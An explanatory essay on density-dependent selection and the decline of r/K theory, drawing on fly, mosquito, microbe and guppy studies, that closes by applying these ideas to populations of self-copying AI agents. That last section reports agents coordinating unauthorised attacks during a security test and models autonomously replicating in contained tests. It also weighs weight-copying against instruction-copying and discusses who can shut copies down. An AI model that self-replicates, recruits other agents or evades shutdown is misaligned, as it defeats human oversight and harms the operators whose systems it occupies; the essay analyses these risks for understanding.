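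MacArthur and Wilson had expected crowding to favour efficient use of food, but the flies evolved to use it less efficiently. When Mueller put single larvae in vials with measured amounts of food, those from the crowded populations needed more food to pupate. A less precise test on groups of 100 larvae had found no consistent difference. Mueller suggests that fast feeders use more energy moving about and pass food through the gut too quickly to extract everything from it. This is a likely explanation, but he had no direct measurements of the larvae's physiology.

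This result fits Masel's distinction between thrift and competitive ability, since neighbours eat whatever a slow, thrifty larva leaves. Mueller also notes that competitive ability alone cannot improve a crowded population's survival, so the better survival must have had other causes, such as safer pupation.

Reznick and colleagues conclude that the fly experiments support the claim that high population density selects for competitive ability, but not the specific life histories that Pianka predicted in his table.

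### The same crowding in a different vial

In Mueller's experiment, the populations differed in when they could breed as well as in crowding. The sparse flies laid their eggs at three to six days old, while the crowded adults could breed for life. A second experiment in the 1990s crowded only the larvae, with about 1,200 to 1,500 in 5 millilitres of food. These flies also evolved to feed faster and convert food into body mass less efficiently, and they came to tolerate the urea and ammonia that build up as larvae foul their food. When some of them returned to moderate densities, their feeding rates soon fell to those of the uncrowded controls. This suggests that fast feeding has a drawback that outweighs its benefits unless larvae are crowded.

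For some years biologists thought this was how fruit flies adapt to crowding. Sarangi, Nagarajan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Evolution of increased larval competitive ability in Drosophila melanogaster* that the adaptation depends on how the experimenter crowds the flies. They used descendants of the control flies from the 1990s experiment and reared about 600 eggs in 1.5 millilitres of food, against about 70 eggs in 6 millilitres for their own controls. Each population had more than 2,000 breeding adults, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the results.

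The crowded flies again became better competitors, but without feeding faster or using food less efficiently. Their traits resembled those the same laboratory had found in two other species, *Drosophila ananassae* and *Drosophila nasuta nasuta*, under similar conditions. Those species reached the size needed to pupate sooner, developed faster and converted food into body mass more efficiently, which is closer to what MacArthur and Wilson expected. Survival from egg to adult rose so much in the new experiment that after 135 generations the researchers needed only 15 vials per population instead of 24.

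Because the flies descended from one of the earlier stocks, differences between species cannot explain why they adapted differently. Sarangi and colleagues hypothesize that the outcome depends on the total amount of food in the vial as well as the number of larvae per millilitre. In theory, the best feeding rate falls as waste becomes more concentrated, so feeding fast may help less when there is little food and it fouls quickly. Biologists therefore cannot predict from crowding alone whether a population will evolve larvae that feed faster or larvae that use food more efficiently.

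### Mosquitoes from crowded and uncrowded bogs

Laboratory selection shows how populations can respond to crowding, but not how wild populations have responded. In *Life-Historical Consequences of Density-Dependent Selection in the Pitcher-Plant Mosquito, Wyeomyia smithii*, Bradshaw and Holzapfel (1989) studied a species unusually well suited to investigating the wild response. Its larvae live only in the water-filled leaves of one species of pitcher plant, which grows from the Gulf of Mexico to northern Canada, and they depend on the insects the leaves catch. In northern Florida, the larvae are short of food all year. Crowding steadily decreases further north, and the number of larvae per captured insect varies 20-fold over the whole range.

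Bradshaw and Holzapfel collected mosquitoes from 12 places between Florida and Ontario and bred them in the laboratory for at least two generations, so that effects of the collected mosquitoes' upbringing would fade. They then raised larvae in living pitcher-plant leaves at 10, 20, 40 or 60 to a leaf. Every leaf received the same 200 freeze-dried fruit flies over three weeks, so each larva's share was 20 flies at the lowest density and about three at the highest.

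Each group's growth rate, estimated from R0 and the generation time, fell steadily as crowding increased, and the decline was the same for mosquitoes from every region. Neither a population's highest growth rate nor its K in the laboratory was related to how crowded it was in the wild. The slight trends were the opposite of what r/K selection predicts. Populations that grew quickly at low density did not grow more slowly at high density, so there was no sign of a trade-off.

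The region a mosquito came from did matter when larvae from different regions shared a leaf. Southern and northern larvae differ in a visible body part, and their hybrids look different from both, so the researchers could mix them and count the descendants of each. At 10 larvae to a leaf, southern and northern mosquitoes did equally well. At 40 to a leaf, they still did equally well when the two groups were kept on separate leaves, but when they shared a leaf, the southern mosquitoes produced far more offspring and had shorter generations. The southern larvae were better at competing with northern larvae, but no better at enduring crowding among themselves.

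A crowded population of strong competitors can grow at the same rate as a crowded population of weak ones, because each individual faces rivals as strong as itself. Measuring each population's growth separately can therefore miss a difference in competitive ability. Bradshaw and Holzapfel warn that it has to be tested by putting the two kinds of competitor together.

Like other work on wild populations, the study has to assume that present densities resemble those of the recent past. The species also appears to have spread from south to north, so northern mosquitoes may have lost competitive ability because they no longer needed it. That would still be an effect of density, but other differences between north and south could have contributed. Southern adults also live longer, and southern females can take a blood meal, which extends their breeding. Bradshaw and Holzapfel think the stage of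 life at which most deaths occur explains these traits better than density does.

Nevertheless, competitive ability increased in every crowded fly and mosquito population where researchers tested it, while growth rates, feeding speed and efficiency in using food changed in only some.

### Bacteria on a daily ration

Experiments on microbes can run for many more generations, but they have not produced a consistent trade-off. The results of Leo Luckinbill's 1978 experiment on *E. coli* disagreed with what Mueller and Ayala later found in flies. *An Experimental Analysis of a Life History Theory* (Luckinbill 1984) continued the work for up to 400 generations, with density-dependent limits on some populations and density-independent limits on others. Bradshaw and Holzapfel judged that experiments on bacteria fitted theories about the timing of deaths, or about spreading risk, better than a theory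 based on density alone.

Richard Lenski's long-running *E. coli* experiment shows in more detail which traits changed. *Population Growth, Dynamics and Evolution in Escherichia coli* (Attar, 2000) reports measurements taken after 2,000 generations and first published in 1994. Twelve populations started from one ancestor. Every day for 300 days, the researchers moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid with a small amount of glucose. The bacteria paused, multiplied until the glucose ran out, usually within ten hours, and then starved until the next day. Each population therefore went from uncrowded to crowded every day.

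When the evolved bacteria competed directly with their ancestor, their growth over the whole daily cycle was about 35% higher. The table gives the ancestor's traits and the average traits of the 12 evolved populations.

| Trait | Ancestor | After 2,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum growth rate, per hour | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Pause before growth, hours | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| Glucose level at which growth is half its maximum, micrograms per millilitre | 0.073 | 0.088 |
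| Cells produced per microgram of glucose | 2.6 million | 1.8 million |
| Volume of a starving cell, femtolitres | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The bacteria evolved to start growing sooner and to grow faster. When each type grew alone on the same amount of glucose, the evolved bacteria reached a population about 30% smaller than their ancestors did. But their cells were also about 85% larger, so the total volume of living cells was about 29% greater. There appears to be a trade-off between r and K if K is measured by the number of cells, but K rose along with r if it is measured by their total volume.

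Attar used a mathematical model of the daily cycle to calculate how strongly natural selection would act on each trait. A 1% increase in the maximum growth rate raises fitness by 1%, and a 1% shorter pause raises it by about 0.26%. A 1% improvement in the ability to grow on scarce glucose raises it by less than 0.01%, because the ancestor keeps growing at more than half its maximum rate until 99.7% of the glucose has gone, which leaves almost no time for that ability to matter. So although the populations became crowded every day, selection mainly favored bacteria that started growing sooner and grew faster before crowding set in.

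In this model, using glucose more efficiently gives a cell no direct advantage unless it also speeds up growth, because rivals in the flask share whatever glucose the cell saves. Fitness rose by 35%, compared with the 21% the model predicted, so the measured traits account for only about 60% of the gain. Some traits also changed without any selection on them. Over two weeks of starvation, which the bacteria had never faced in the experiment, the evolved cells died about 30% more slowly than their ancestor.

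### When fast growth raises K

A much larger set of measurements shows when to expect the trade-off. Wei and Zhang (2019), in *Environment-dependent pleiotropic effects of mutations on the maximum growth rate r*, estimated r and K for more than 7,000 yeast strains from crosses between a North American and a West African strain. Another team had grown each strain on nine different media and counted the cells every 20 minutes for three days. The logistic equation fit the growth of nearly all the strains very closely.

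On six of the nine media, strains with a higher r tended to have a lower K. The strongest of these correlations was −0.52, where −1 would mean that r and K ranked the strains in exactly opposite orders. On the other three media, which contained salt, caffeine or galactose, strains with a higher r tended to have a higher K, with a correlation of up to 0.53. The lower the strains' average r on a medium, the more positive the correlation. Wei and Zhang found no correlation when they ran the same analysis on simulated data with no link between r and K, so the method itself did not produce the pattern.

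Individual genetic variants followed the same pattern. One changed r and K in the same direction on salt and galactose, but in opposite directions on three other media. Whether a gene or a species trades off r against K can therefore depend on the growth medium.

Wei and Zhang explain the reversal by two opposing effects. Cells that extract energy from food faster usually extract less of it in total, which lowers K. But cells also use energy to stay alive, and a slow-growing cell uses more energy this way before it divides. Faster growth therefore leaves more energy for new cells, which raises K.

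As a hypothetical example, suppose that building a cell takes 10 units of energy and staying alive takes 1 unit an hour. A mutation doubles the cell's growth rate but reduces the energy it gets from food by 10%.

| | Poor medium | Rich medium |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate per hour, before and after | 0.1 → 0.2 | 1 → 2 |
| Hours to divide | 6.9 → 3.5 | 0.7 → 0.35 |
| Energy used per new cell | 16.9 → 13.5 | 10.7 → 10.3 |
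| Effect on K | up 13% | down 7% |

In the poor medium, the mutation saves more on staying alive than it loses in wasted food. In the rich medium, the cells divide so fast that there was little to save. (The example leaves out the slowing of growth as food runs short, which Wei and Zhang's model includes.)

The yeast study measured existing variation between strains and did not breed yeast under crowding, but selection acts on this kind of variation. Selecting for a higher r would tend to raise K on a poor medium and lower it on a rich one, so biologists have to measure the relationship under the conditions in which the population lives.

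### Shared flasks and sealed droplets

In microbes, the trade-off is often between growth rate and yield, which is the amount of new cells that a given amount of food produces. Growth rate equals yield multiplied by the rate at which a cell takes up food, so a cell can grow faster with a lower yield if its uptake rises by a larger factor than its yield falls. The review *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* describes how fast-growing yeast ferments part of its sugar into alcohol and gains much less energy from that part than it would by burning it with oxygen.

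Masel's droplet scheme makes natural selection favour yield over speed. *Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield* predicts the same effect in nature wherever microbes live in isolated places with limited food.

*Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* (2023) describes an experiment with two strains of *Lactococcus lactis*, a milk bacterium. The ordinary strain turns glucose into lactate and gains two molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, from each molecule of glucose. A mutant that cannot make lactate this way uses another route, which yields three ATP but makes it grow more slowly. Researchers enclosed cells of both strains in tiny droplets, let them grow and transferred them to new droplets. The slower, more efficient mutant became more common with each transfer.

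Suppose each droplet starts with one cell and runs out of food before the next transfer. Suppose also that a droplet can feed 100 cells of the fast strain or 150 of the efficient one, in proportion to their two and three ATP. Starting from equal numbers, the efficient strain makes up 60% of all cells after one round and 88% after five. If the two strains instead share a flask, and the fast strain doubles six times per round while the efficient one doubles five times, the efficient strain falls from the same start to 33% after one round and 3% after five.

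Both conditions matter. If cells of the two strains land in the same droplet, the fast strain takes most of the food, as it would in a flask. If the researcher opens the droplets while there is still food left, speed counts again. (At an average of 0.1 cells per droplet, about 95% of the occupied droplets hold a single cell.)

The same method can preserve slow-growing species that laboratory cultures usually lose. In the 2023 experiments, researchers grew bacteria from human stool in droplets and found more of the slower-growing kinds. They think this happened because the droplets kept the fast growers away from food the slow ones needed.

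## Why did biologists drop the r/K scheme, and what replaced it?

Ecologists began to criticise Pianka's table in 1974 because it attributed every life history to crowding, although other causes can produce the same traits. Over the next decade, most of them turned to demographic theory, which predicts what natural selection favours from the ages at which organisms breed and die. Later versions of the theory included crowding as one influence among several.

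### Labelling species first and explaining them afterwards

One of the first critics, Donald Tinkle, had led the 1970 survey of 88 lizard species. In 1974 he, Henry Wilbur and James Collins wrote that explanations based on a single selective pressure, "however simple and appealing, have obscured rather than elucidated the evolution of life histories" (quoted in Reznick et al.). They thought predation and variable environments had to matter as well.

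Stephen Stearns reviewed the theory in the *Quarterly Review of Biology* in 1976. He complained that researchers applied r/K selection with too little rigour and too simple a view of natural selection. A year later, in *The Evolution of Life History Traits*, he wrote that he could not tell which of several possible causes had produced the pattern in his own data. He concluded that the theory was not yet precise enough for a decisive experiment to refute it.

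A study of two North American lizards illustrates the critics' point. Earlier work had found that the eastern fence lizard (*Sceloporus undulatus*) matures earlier than the sagebrush lizard (*Sceloporus graciosus*) and lays more clutches in a season. In 1976 Derickson therefore classed the fence lizard as r-selected and the sagebrush lizard as K-selected, at least relative to each other. From these labels, Derickson predicted that the fence lizard would have more food available, store more fat, use it up faster when food ran short and extract energy from food less efficiently. It would also produce more young per season and put less into each one.

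Most of these predictions held. But Derickson had assigned the labels from a brief description of each species, without testing whether crowding had shaped either one. The prediction about fat depended on fence lizards having more food, which Derickson checked only superficially. Nobody knew how much either population rose and fell, whether crowding limited it, or at what ages its members died.

Predators could also explain these findings. If they killed many adult fence lizards, early breeders would leave the most descendants, and the survivors would have more food because there were fewer of them. The successful predictions are therefore weak evidence about crowding. Reznick and colleagues do credit Derickson with comparing fat storage and metabolism between species before most other researchers thought to do so.

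Parry (1981) and Stearns both objected that researchers commonly classified a species by matching a rough description of its habitat to a few traits, without measuring what limited its numbers or testing what had caused the traits. Some species also fitted neither the r nor the K category. Sea turtles, for example, live long and lay many eggs.

Stearns, in *The Evolution of Life Histories* (1992), called the r/K explanation "suggestive and influential but incorrect". He wrote that no single approach gives a satisfying answer to a question such as why albatrosses lay one egg. He wanted to combine demography, genetics, trade-offs and the ancestry of species, but he knew of no study that had combined all four for one organism. Pianka's textbook had a subsection on r and K selection in its first edition (1974), but the sixth (2000) treated the scheme as one axis of variation among others.

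### Births and deaths by age

Demographic theory starts from an equation that, unlike the logistic, accounts for births and deaths at each age. Leonhard Euler derived it in the eighteenth century and Alfred Lotka rediscovered it in the early twentieth.

Let l(x) be the proportion of newborn females that survive to age x, and m(x) the average number of daughters that a female has at that age. Let λ be the factor by which the population multiplies each year, so that r is the natural logarithm of λ. Once the mix of ages has settled down, λ is the positive number that satisfies the Euler-Lotka equation:

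1 = l(1)m(1)/λ + l(2)m(2)/λ² + l(3)m(3)/λ³ + …

Lifetime reproductive success is the same sum without the division:

R0 = l(1)m(1) + l(2)m(2) + l(3)m(3) + …

Suppose every female survives to age 2 and has one daughter at age 1 and two at age 2. Her R0 is 3. The population doubles every year, because 1/2 + 2/4 = 1. A daughter born a year later counts for half as much, since she joins a population twice the size.

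R0 is above 1 exactly when λ is above 1, so either measure shows whether a type is growing. But the two can rank types differently, because R0 doesn't account for how long a type takes to produce its daughters.

### Why it matters which ages die

Suppose two invented types breed once and then die. A female of type X leaves 2 daughters at age 1, and a female of type Y leaves 3 at age 2. If none die before breeding, X doubles every year and Y triples every two years, which is a factor of 1.73 a year. The table shows how the yearly growth factor changes when deaths fall at different ages and nothing else limits the population.

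| Extra deaths | X | Y | Faster type |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.00 | 1.73 | X |
| half of every age group, every year | 1.00 | 0.87 | X |
| half of all newborns in their first year only | 1.00 | 1.22 | Y |
| half of those still alive in their second year only | 2.00 | 1.22 | X |

Heavy losses among newborns help Y, because X's descendants go through the dangerous first year every year and Y's only every second year. Deaths in the second year hurt only Y. Deaths that fall equally on all ages halve both growth factors and don't change the ranking.

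The same pattern holds for more realistic life histories. When more adults die, selection favours earlier maturity and greater reproductive effort, the share of an organism's resources that goes into breeding rather than growth or survival. It favours later maturity and less effort when more juveniles die. An equal rise in mortality at all ages changes neither trait, because it multiplies every type's λ by the same number.

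This conflicts with parts of Pianka's table. He listed heavy losses among the young alongside early breeding, but the demographic calculation links them to late breeding. He also listed catastrophic deaths that strike regardless of crowding in the r column, but such deaths do not favour early breeding if they strike all ages alike and nothing else limits the population.

### Choosing between r and R0

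The early demographic models had a gap of their own, because they mostly let populations grow without limit. When crowding does limit a population, its numbers rise until each female leaves one daughter on average. If crowding works by lowering survival, the type that can still replace itself at the lowest survival wins, because it pushes survival below the level that its rival needs. (Tilman's rule for competition over food has the same logic.)

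| | X | Y | Better type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth factor without crowding | 2 | 1.73 | X |
| R0 without crowding | 2 | 3 | Y |
| Survival needed if crowding kills only newborns | 1/2 | 1/3 | Y |
| Yearly survival needed if crowding kills every age equally | 0.50 | 0.58 | X |

If crowding kills only newborns, a population of Ys grows until a third of its newborns survive, since 3 × 1/3 = 1. An X then leaves only two thirds of a daughter on average, so X can't invade. If crowding instead cuts survival equally in every year of life, a population of Xs grows until half survive each year. Only a quarter of newborn Ys then live to age 2, so a newborn Y leaves 0.75 daughters on average. Y wins in the first case because it has the higher R0, and X wins in the second because it has the higher r.

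The example follows a model in *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (2004), by the Dutch mathematician Odo Diekmann, of organisms that breed once, at either age 1 or age 2. Under crowding of newborns, early breeding wins if its number of daughters exceeds the late breeder's number multiplied by the chance of surviving the second year. Under equal crowding at all ages, early breeding wins if its number exceeds the square root of that product. X's 2 daughters lie between 1.73 and 3, so Y wins under crowding of newborns and X wins under equal crowding. If half of the Ys died in their second year for reasons unrelated to crowding, their 3 daughters would count as 1.5, and X would win in both cases.

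Diekmann explains how selection can maximise R0 even though every stable population has an R0 of exactly 1. When crowding lowers newborn survival, R0 is that survival multiplied by a number that depends only on the organism's traits. Selection raises this number, and the population then grows until survival has fallen enough to bring R0 back to 1. He calls this a pessimization principle because the population's living conditions keep getting worse.

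Sometimes no single measure works. Suppose newborns compete only with newborns, and yearlings that wait to breed compete only with one another. When few wait, most survive their second year, and waiting leaves more daughters than breeding early. As more wait, fewer survive. In the example, early breeders have 2 daughters and those that wait have 3 if they survive, so the two ways of breeding do equally well when two thirds survive. Both persist if the second year gets crowded enough for survival to fall that far.

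Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, had already drawn the general conclusion from a hypothetical organism's best age at maturity. Depending on how crowding acts, selection may maximise lifetime offspring, the growth rate or one of many other quantities, so a biologist has to specify how density limits the population before predicting anything. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize*, worked out the exact conditions under which selection maximises anything at all, and those under which that quantity is simply r or R0. (For AI agents that copy themselves, the corresponding question would be whether a shortage of computing power stops new copies from starting or shuts down copies already running.)

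The British biologist Brian Charlesworth had shown in 1980 that the rule about equal deaths at all ages depends on which ages crowding affects. An equal rise in mortality still has no effect on selection if crowding affects all ages alike, but it favours earlier maturity if crowding affects only juveniles.

X and Y show why. Crowding kills only newborns, and Y is winning when a predator starts taking a fixed share of every age group each year. The population thins out, so more newborns survive, which makes up for some of the losses. But only Y has to survive a second year, and nothing makes up for the losses in that year. If the predator takes more than a third of each age group every year, X wins. At 40%, for example, an uncrowded X leaves an average of 1.2 daughters and an uncrowded Y only 1.08.

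### Guppies above and below the waterfalls

The best-known field test of demographic theory studied guppies in the streams of Trinidad's Northern Range mountains. In the lower reaches, guppies live alongside larger fish such as the pike cichlid, which is good at catching adult guppies. Waterfalls and rapids keep these predators out of the upper reaches, where the only other fish is a killifish that eats young guppies. The theory therefore predicts that guppies below the falls will mature earlier and put more into breeding.

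David Reznick and his colleagues found this difference in wild fish from many streams, and it remained when they bred the fish in the laboratory, so it is at least partly genetic. They found it again on the northern slope of the mountains, where the predators are almost all different species. They also moved guppies from below the falls to guppy-free streams above the falls. With fewer predators, the descendants evolved towards the later-maturing life history of the other upstream fish. This experiment is stronger evidence than any comparison of streams, because it changed the predators and then measured the response.

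The first explanation still fitted poorly with the death rates researchers measured by marking and recapturing wild guppies. More fish died below the falls, but the extra deaths fell about equally on fish of all sizes. If size is a fair guide to age, demographic theory without crowding predicts no change in this case. Charlesworth's result could resolve this, because equal extra deaths would favour early maturity if crowding mainly kills the young.

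A simulation supported the same conclusion. It used growth and death rates from each kind of stream, and age at maturity and number of young from each kind of guppy. Every simulated population started with 150 fish.

| Guppies from | Living in | Populations extinct within three years | Average size of survivors after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| below the falls | below the falls | 4 of 20 | 97 |
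| below the falls | above the falls | 0 of 9 | over 1,000, within the first year |
| above the falls | above the falls | 0 of 20 | 320 |
| above the falls | below the falls | 15 of 20 | 11 |

In the simulation, the fish from below the falls did better in both places. This implies that the slower life history should not evolve above the falls, but in the real streams it did. Reznick and colleagues suspect that the simulation was wrong because it left out crowding. A later analysis that included crowding found that the two life histories had equal fitness, each in its own environment.

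Streams below the falls have more food as well as large predators, because they are wider and let in more light, so more algae grow there. Predation also leaves more food and space for the surviving guppies. In a study of 14 pools, the total weight of guppies per area of stream was only a quarter as much below the falls as above them. Guppies below the falls also grew faster and to a larger size, but laboratory tests found no genetic basis for this, so the likely cause is better feeding. Among streams without the large predators, guppies also grow faster where the canopy is more open, which shows that light can affect growth on its own.

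Later work strengthened the case for crowding. *Density-Dependent Selection*, a 2023 review by Travis, Bassar, Reznick and two colleagues, reports that after guppies were moved to new streams, the males evolved later maturity only once their populations had become dense. The fish had escaped the large predators from the start, so lower mortality alone does not explain well why the change came late. Guppies from dense populations also compete better, both against other guppies and against another species. Predators seem to affect guppy evolution partly by killing fish and partly by keeping the survivors uncrowded and well fed.

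Predictions from demographic theory depend heavily on the details of the model. Gadgil and Bossert argued in 1970 that scarce food favours later maturity and less reproductive effort. Kozłowski and his colleagues predicted the opposite in 1987, because they measured fitness differently and assumed different links between food, survival and the number of young. Pianka's table pairs a variable climate with breeding once, but early models predicted that organisms should spread their breeding over several years if juvenile survival varies from year to year. Later analyses showed that this prediction holds only in special cases.

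### The fast-slow continuum

Pianka's table did describe a real pattern. Animals that mature late tend to live long and, among mammals and birds, to have few, large young. Ecologists now call this pattern the fast-slow continuum, a term Sæther introduced in 1987. The name describes the pace of life without attributing it to crowding.

According to Del Giudice's 2020 review, *Rethinking the Fast-Slow Continuum of Individual Differences*, a single axis from fast to slow typically accounts for 70–80% of the variation in mammals' life-history traits, or about 30–50% after correcting for body size. A second, largely independent axis accounts for another 10–15%, or 20–30% after the same correction. It separates species such as gazelles, which bear well-developed young after a long pregnancy, from species such as kangaroos, whose young depend on their mothers for much longer. Researchers have found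 similar continua in birds, fish, reptiles, insects and plants.

Critics doubt that one continuum fits all of these groups. Bielby and colleagues (2007) found two axes in mammals that did not match the usual picture, and Jeschke and Kokko (2009) concluded from data on more than 2,000 species of fish, mammals and birds that no single definition of fast and slow fits them all. For example, larger, longer-lived fish lay more eggs, whereas larger mammals have fewer young. Stearns, who had described the pattern in mammals in 1983, also later questioned how robust it is.

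Del Giudice, a psychologist who defends the continuum, replies that some of this disagreement comes from the statistics. These studies combine many correlated traits into a few axes, and he argues that Bielby and colleagues rotated theirs inappropriately. When he reanalysed their data, he recovered Stearns's pattern. He accepts that the difference between fish and mammals is real, and suggests that extra eggs do for a large fish what larger young do for a large mammal. His reply defends the pattern in mammals fairly well, but "fast" and "slow" still mean somewhat different things in different groups.

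Nobody has a complete explanation of the continuum. A common suggestion is that high mortality pushes species towards the fast end. Del Giudice notes that mortality that is equal at every age can do this only if crowding affects births or the survival of the young, as Charlesworth's result implies. Another theory is that body size sets the pace of life through metabolism, but the continuum largely remains when researchers control for size.

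Some biologists have also gone back to r and K. Del Giudice says the claim that the field abandoned them is exaggerated, and cites recent models by Steinar Engen, Bernt-Erik Sæther and Russell Lande in which, as in Roughgarden's, variable environments favour fast growth. These models assume, without explaining why, that early breeders suffer more from crowding. Even strong crowding can favour early breeding and short lives if organisms face a high, unavoidable risk of death.

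Psychologists have extended the continuum to differences between individual people. Del Giudice thinks the idea can be useful there, but he agrees with critics that the research has become cut off from mathematical work on life histories and often treats tentative hypotheses as established.

### Density-dependent selection after r/K

Travis and colleagues' search found 2,555 papers on density-dependent selection published between 1981 and 2020, compared with 24,672 on sexual selection. They think that oversimplified predictions, and their failure in experiments, put many biologists off the subject.

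One such prediction was that a higher r always comes with a lower K. Travis and colleagues test it with a model in which a consumer eats a food that regrows. Invented numbers can illustrate the result. The food has an r of 1 and would reach 100 units if nothing ate it. The original consumer feeds at a rate of 0.02, turns each unit of food into 0.1 offspring and has a death rate of 0.1. One mutant doubles the feeding rate, and another doubles the number of offspring per unit of food.

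| Consumer | r | K | Food left when births balance deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.1 | 25 | 50 |
| feeds twice as fast | 0.3 | 19 | 25 |
| uses food twice as efficiently | 0.3 | 38 | 25 |

Either mutant replaces the original, because it can live on half as much food. The faster feeder lowers the population by a quarter, while the more efficient one raises it by half. In this model only changes in feeding rate can produce a trade-off between r and K, and only above a certain rate (0.02 in the example). Below that rate, feeding faster raises both r and K.

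Travis and colleagues also explain why Pianka's list fits the pace of life better than it fits crowding. If crowding reduces births but not survival, the longer-lived type wins, much as in the nest-box example, because it needs fewer births to maintain its numbers. Travis and colleagues count this as r-selection because crowding does not affect survival. Long life, which Pianka put in the K column, therefore belongs in the r column in this case.

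Some field results are close to what Pianka would have expected, but not all. In great tits, a small songbird, selection favours large clutches in sparse years and small ones in crowded years. Among side-blotched lizards, orange-throated females, which lay many eggs, do best when the population is sparse, and yellow-throated ones, which lay large eggs, do best when it is dense. When researchers changed the density of brown anole lizards on seven islands over three years, crowding favoured larger bodies. The pattern was reversed in a long-studied population of wild Soay sheep, where selection favoured large bodies and long generations at low density, and small bodies and short generations at high density.

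The review also provides evidence against Mallet's suspicion that variants within a species rarely change rank with crowding. Travis and colleagues list 34 tests of whether genetically different individuals or populations respond differently to density or to a stand-in for it, such as food supply, and 31 found that they do. Most of the published work reports that the ranking changes. These studies are not a direct test of Mallet's suspicion, since many measured single traits and not growth rates, and some found the effect in only a few of the traits they examined.

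Evidence that crowding has driven evolution in the wild is harder to get. An earlier paper, *Evolution in Population Parameters*, distinguished density-dependent fitness, in which crowding lowers survival or births, from density-dependent selection, in which crowding changes which type does best. Empirical studies clearly showed density-dependent fitness, but evidence for density-dependent selection was much less common. Biologists lacked compelling evidence for it even in the least killifish, a closely studied fish whose life history looks like a response to crowding.

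By 2023 Travis and colleagues could say that density-dependent selection is not rare, but that biologists do not understand it well. They extended the idea beyond competition for food to include predators and diseases whose effects grow with crowding. To predict correctly how this selection will act, biologists need to know which of these factors limits the population, which births or deaths it affects and at what stage of life, and how different genotypes respond. Few studies have established all of this for any one species.

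## What would limit a population of self-copying AI agents?

We can also ask what limits a population of self-copying AI agents, and which births or deaths that limit affects. But agents don't hatch or grow old, so we first have to define an individual, a birth and a death.

### Births, deaths and population size

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, define a population as a set of active AI systems that can try to establish further active systems. Each system is one copy, however many machines or processes it uses, so a lead agent and ten subagents that act as a single system count once. A stored file of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) doesn't count until a computer runs it, and moving or restarting an agent doesn't add a copy.

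A birth occurs when another system joins the population and can contribute to later attempts. An existing copy may start a new agent or recruit one that is already running. Crawley and Tanaka give an example of recruitment from July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a security test shared findings on a message board and coordinated unauthorised attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

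Starting new copies and recruiting existing agents both raise the population, but they have different evolutionary effects. A new copy inherits its parent's model or instructions, so it belongs to the same lineage (an agent and all copies descended from it). A recruited agent keeps its own traits, so unless it also adopts the recruiter's instructions, the recruiter has passed on nothing that natural selection could act on.

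A copy dies when it stops running. It may have used up its compute budget or lost access to something it needs, or someone may have detected it and shut it down. Suppose a fifth of all copies stop each week, whatever their age, and each copy starts an average of 0.3 others a week. Then r is 0.1 per week. A copy runs for five weeks on average, so its R0 is 1.5.

The carrying capacity, K, can be much lower than the number of copies the world's computers could run, just as 100 nest boxes supported only 80 birds.

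Engineers have considered similar limits for physical machines that copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists four conditions for continuous exponential growth: plentiful inputs, unrestricted disposal of outputs, room to spread and a low enough death rate. Lack of room is a serious problem for self-copying factories that spread over a flat surface such as the Moon's. A machine surrounded by its neighbours can't build any more, so only those at the edge multiply and growth slows from exponential to quadratic. Software agents mostly escape this limit, because a copy can start on any machine its parent can reach over a network. They still need inputs, and people can still shut them down.

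Freitas and Merkle also suggested that replicators might shift from r-selection to K-selection as their population grew. They associated K-selection with few offspring and slow development, and called the r/K scheme generally accepted, although most biologists had abandoned that version of it by 2004.

### Copying the model or only the instructions

An agent consists of a model, which does the reasoning, and a much smaller set of instructions, memories and tools that direct it. Some agents would copy both, so each copy would need hardware that can run the model. Others would copy only the smaller set and pay a company to run the model through an API. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay from early 2026, describes this cheaper method for agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. The table compares the two methods, using the essay's file sizes.

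| | Copies the model weights | Copies only the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the files | about 1 terabyte for a model with 500 billion parameters | about 50 kilobytes |
| Time to send them at 10 megabits per second | about nine days | a fraction of a second |
| What each copy needs | a machine with suitable chips | a small server, access to a model, and money |
| What is likely to run short | free machines | paying work and accounts |
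| Who can stop a copy | whoever controls its machine | the server's host, the model provider or the payment company |

(Between data centres, the terabyte would take far less time, about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.)

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, showed in contained tests that agents can copy a model to other machines and that the new copies can do the same.

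The hardware they used gives an idea of what each copy needs. Models with 27 or 35 billion parameters ran on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 122 billion parameters needed two of the newer H100s. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world's AI chips have the combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s. At two H100s per copy, that would be enough for roughly 7.5 million copies of the larger model if nobody else used the chips. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Epoch AI compares chips by speed and a copy also needs enough memory.

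Other users already occupy most of that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Several of them rent out chips, so an agent with money and an account could use some of these machines. But customer checks at a few companies could affect a large share of the places where a copy might run.

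The number of places depends not only on the number of chips but also on how slowly a copy can work and still do what it needs to do. One machine can run a model for many agents at once, but each of them then runs more slowly. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports a test of how many coding agents a system can serve while each still receives text at a set speed, such as 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text). The lower the required speed, the more agents fit.

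A copy with its own model on a machine can work without a model provider, and Air and colleagues note that people would have to disable every such copy separately. If these copies pay no rent, a shortage of machines mostly prevents new copies from starting and doesn't stop the ones already running. Crowding works the same way in the nest-box model, where adults keep their boxes and newborns die.

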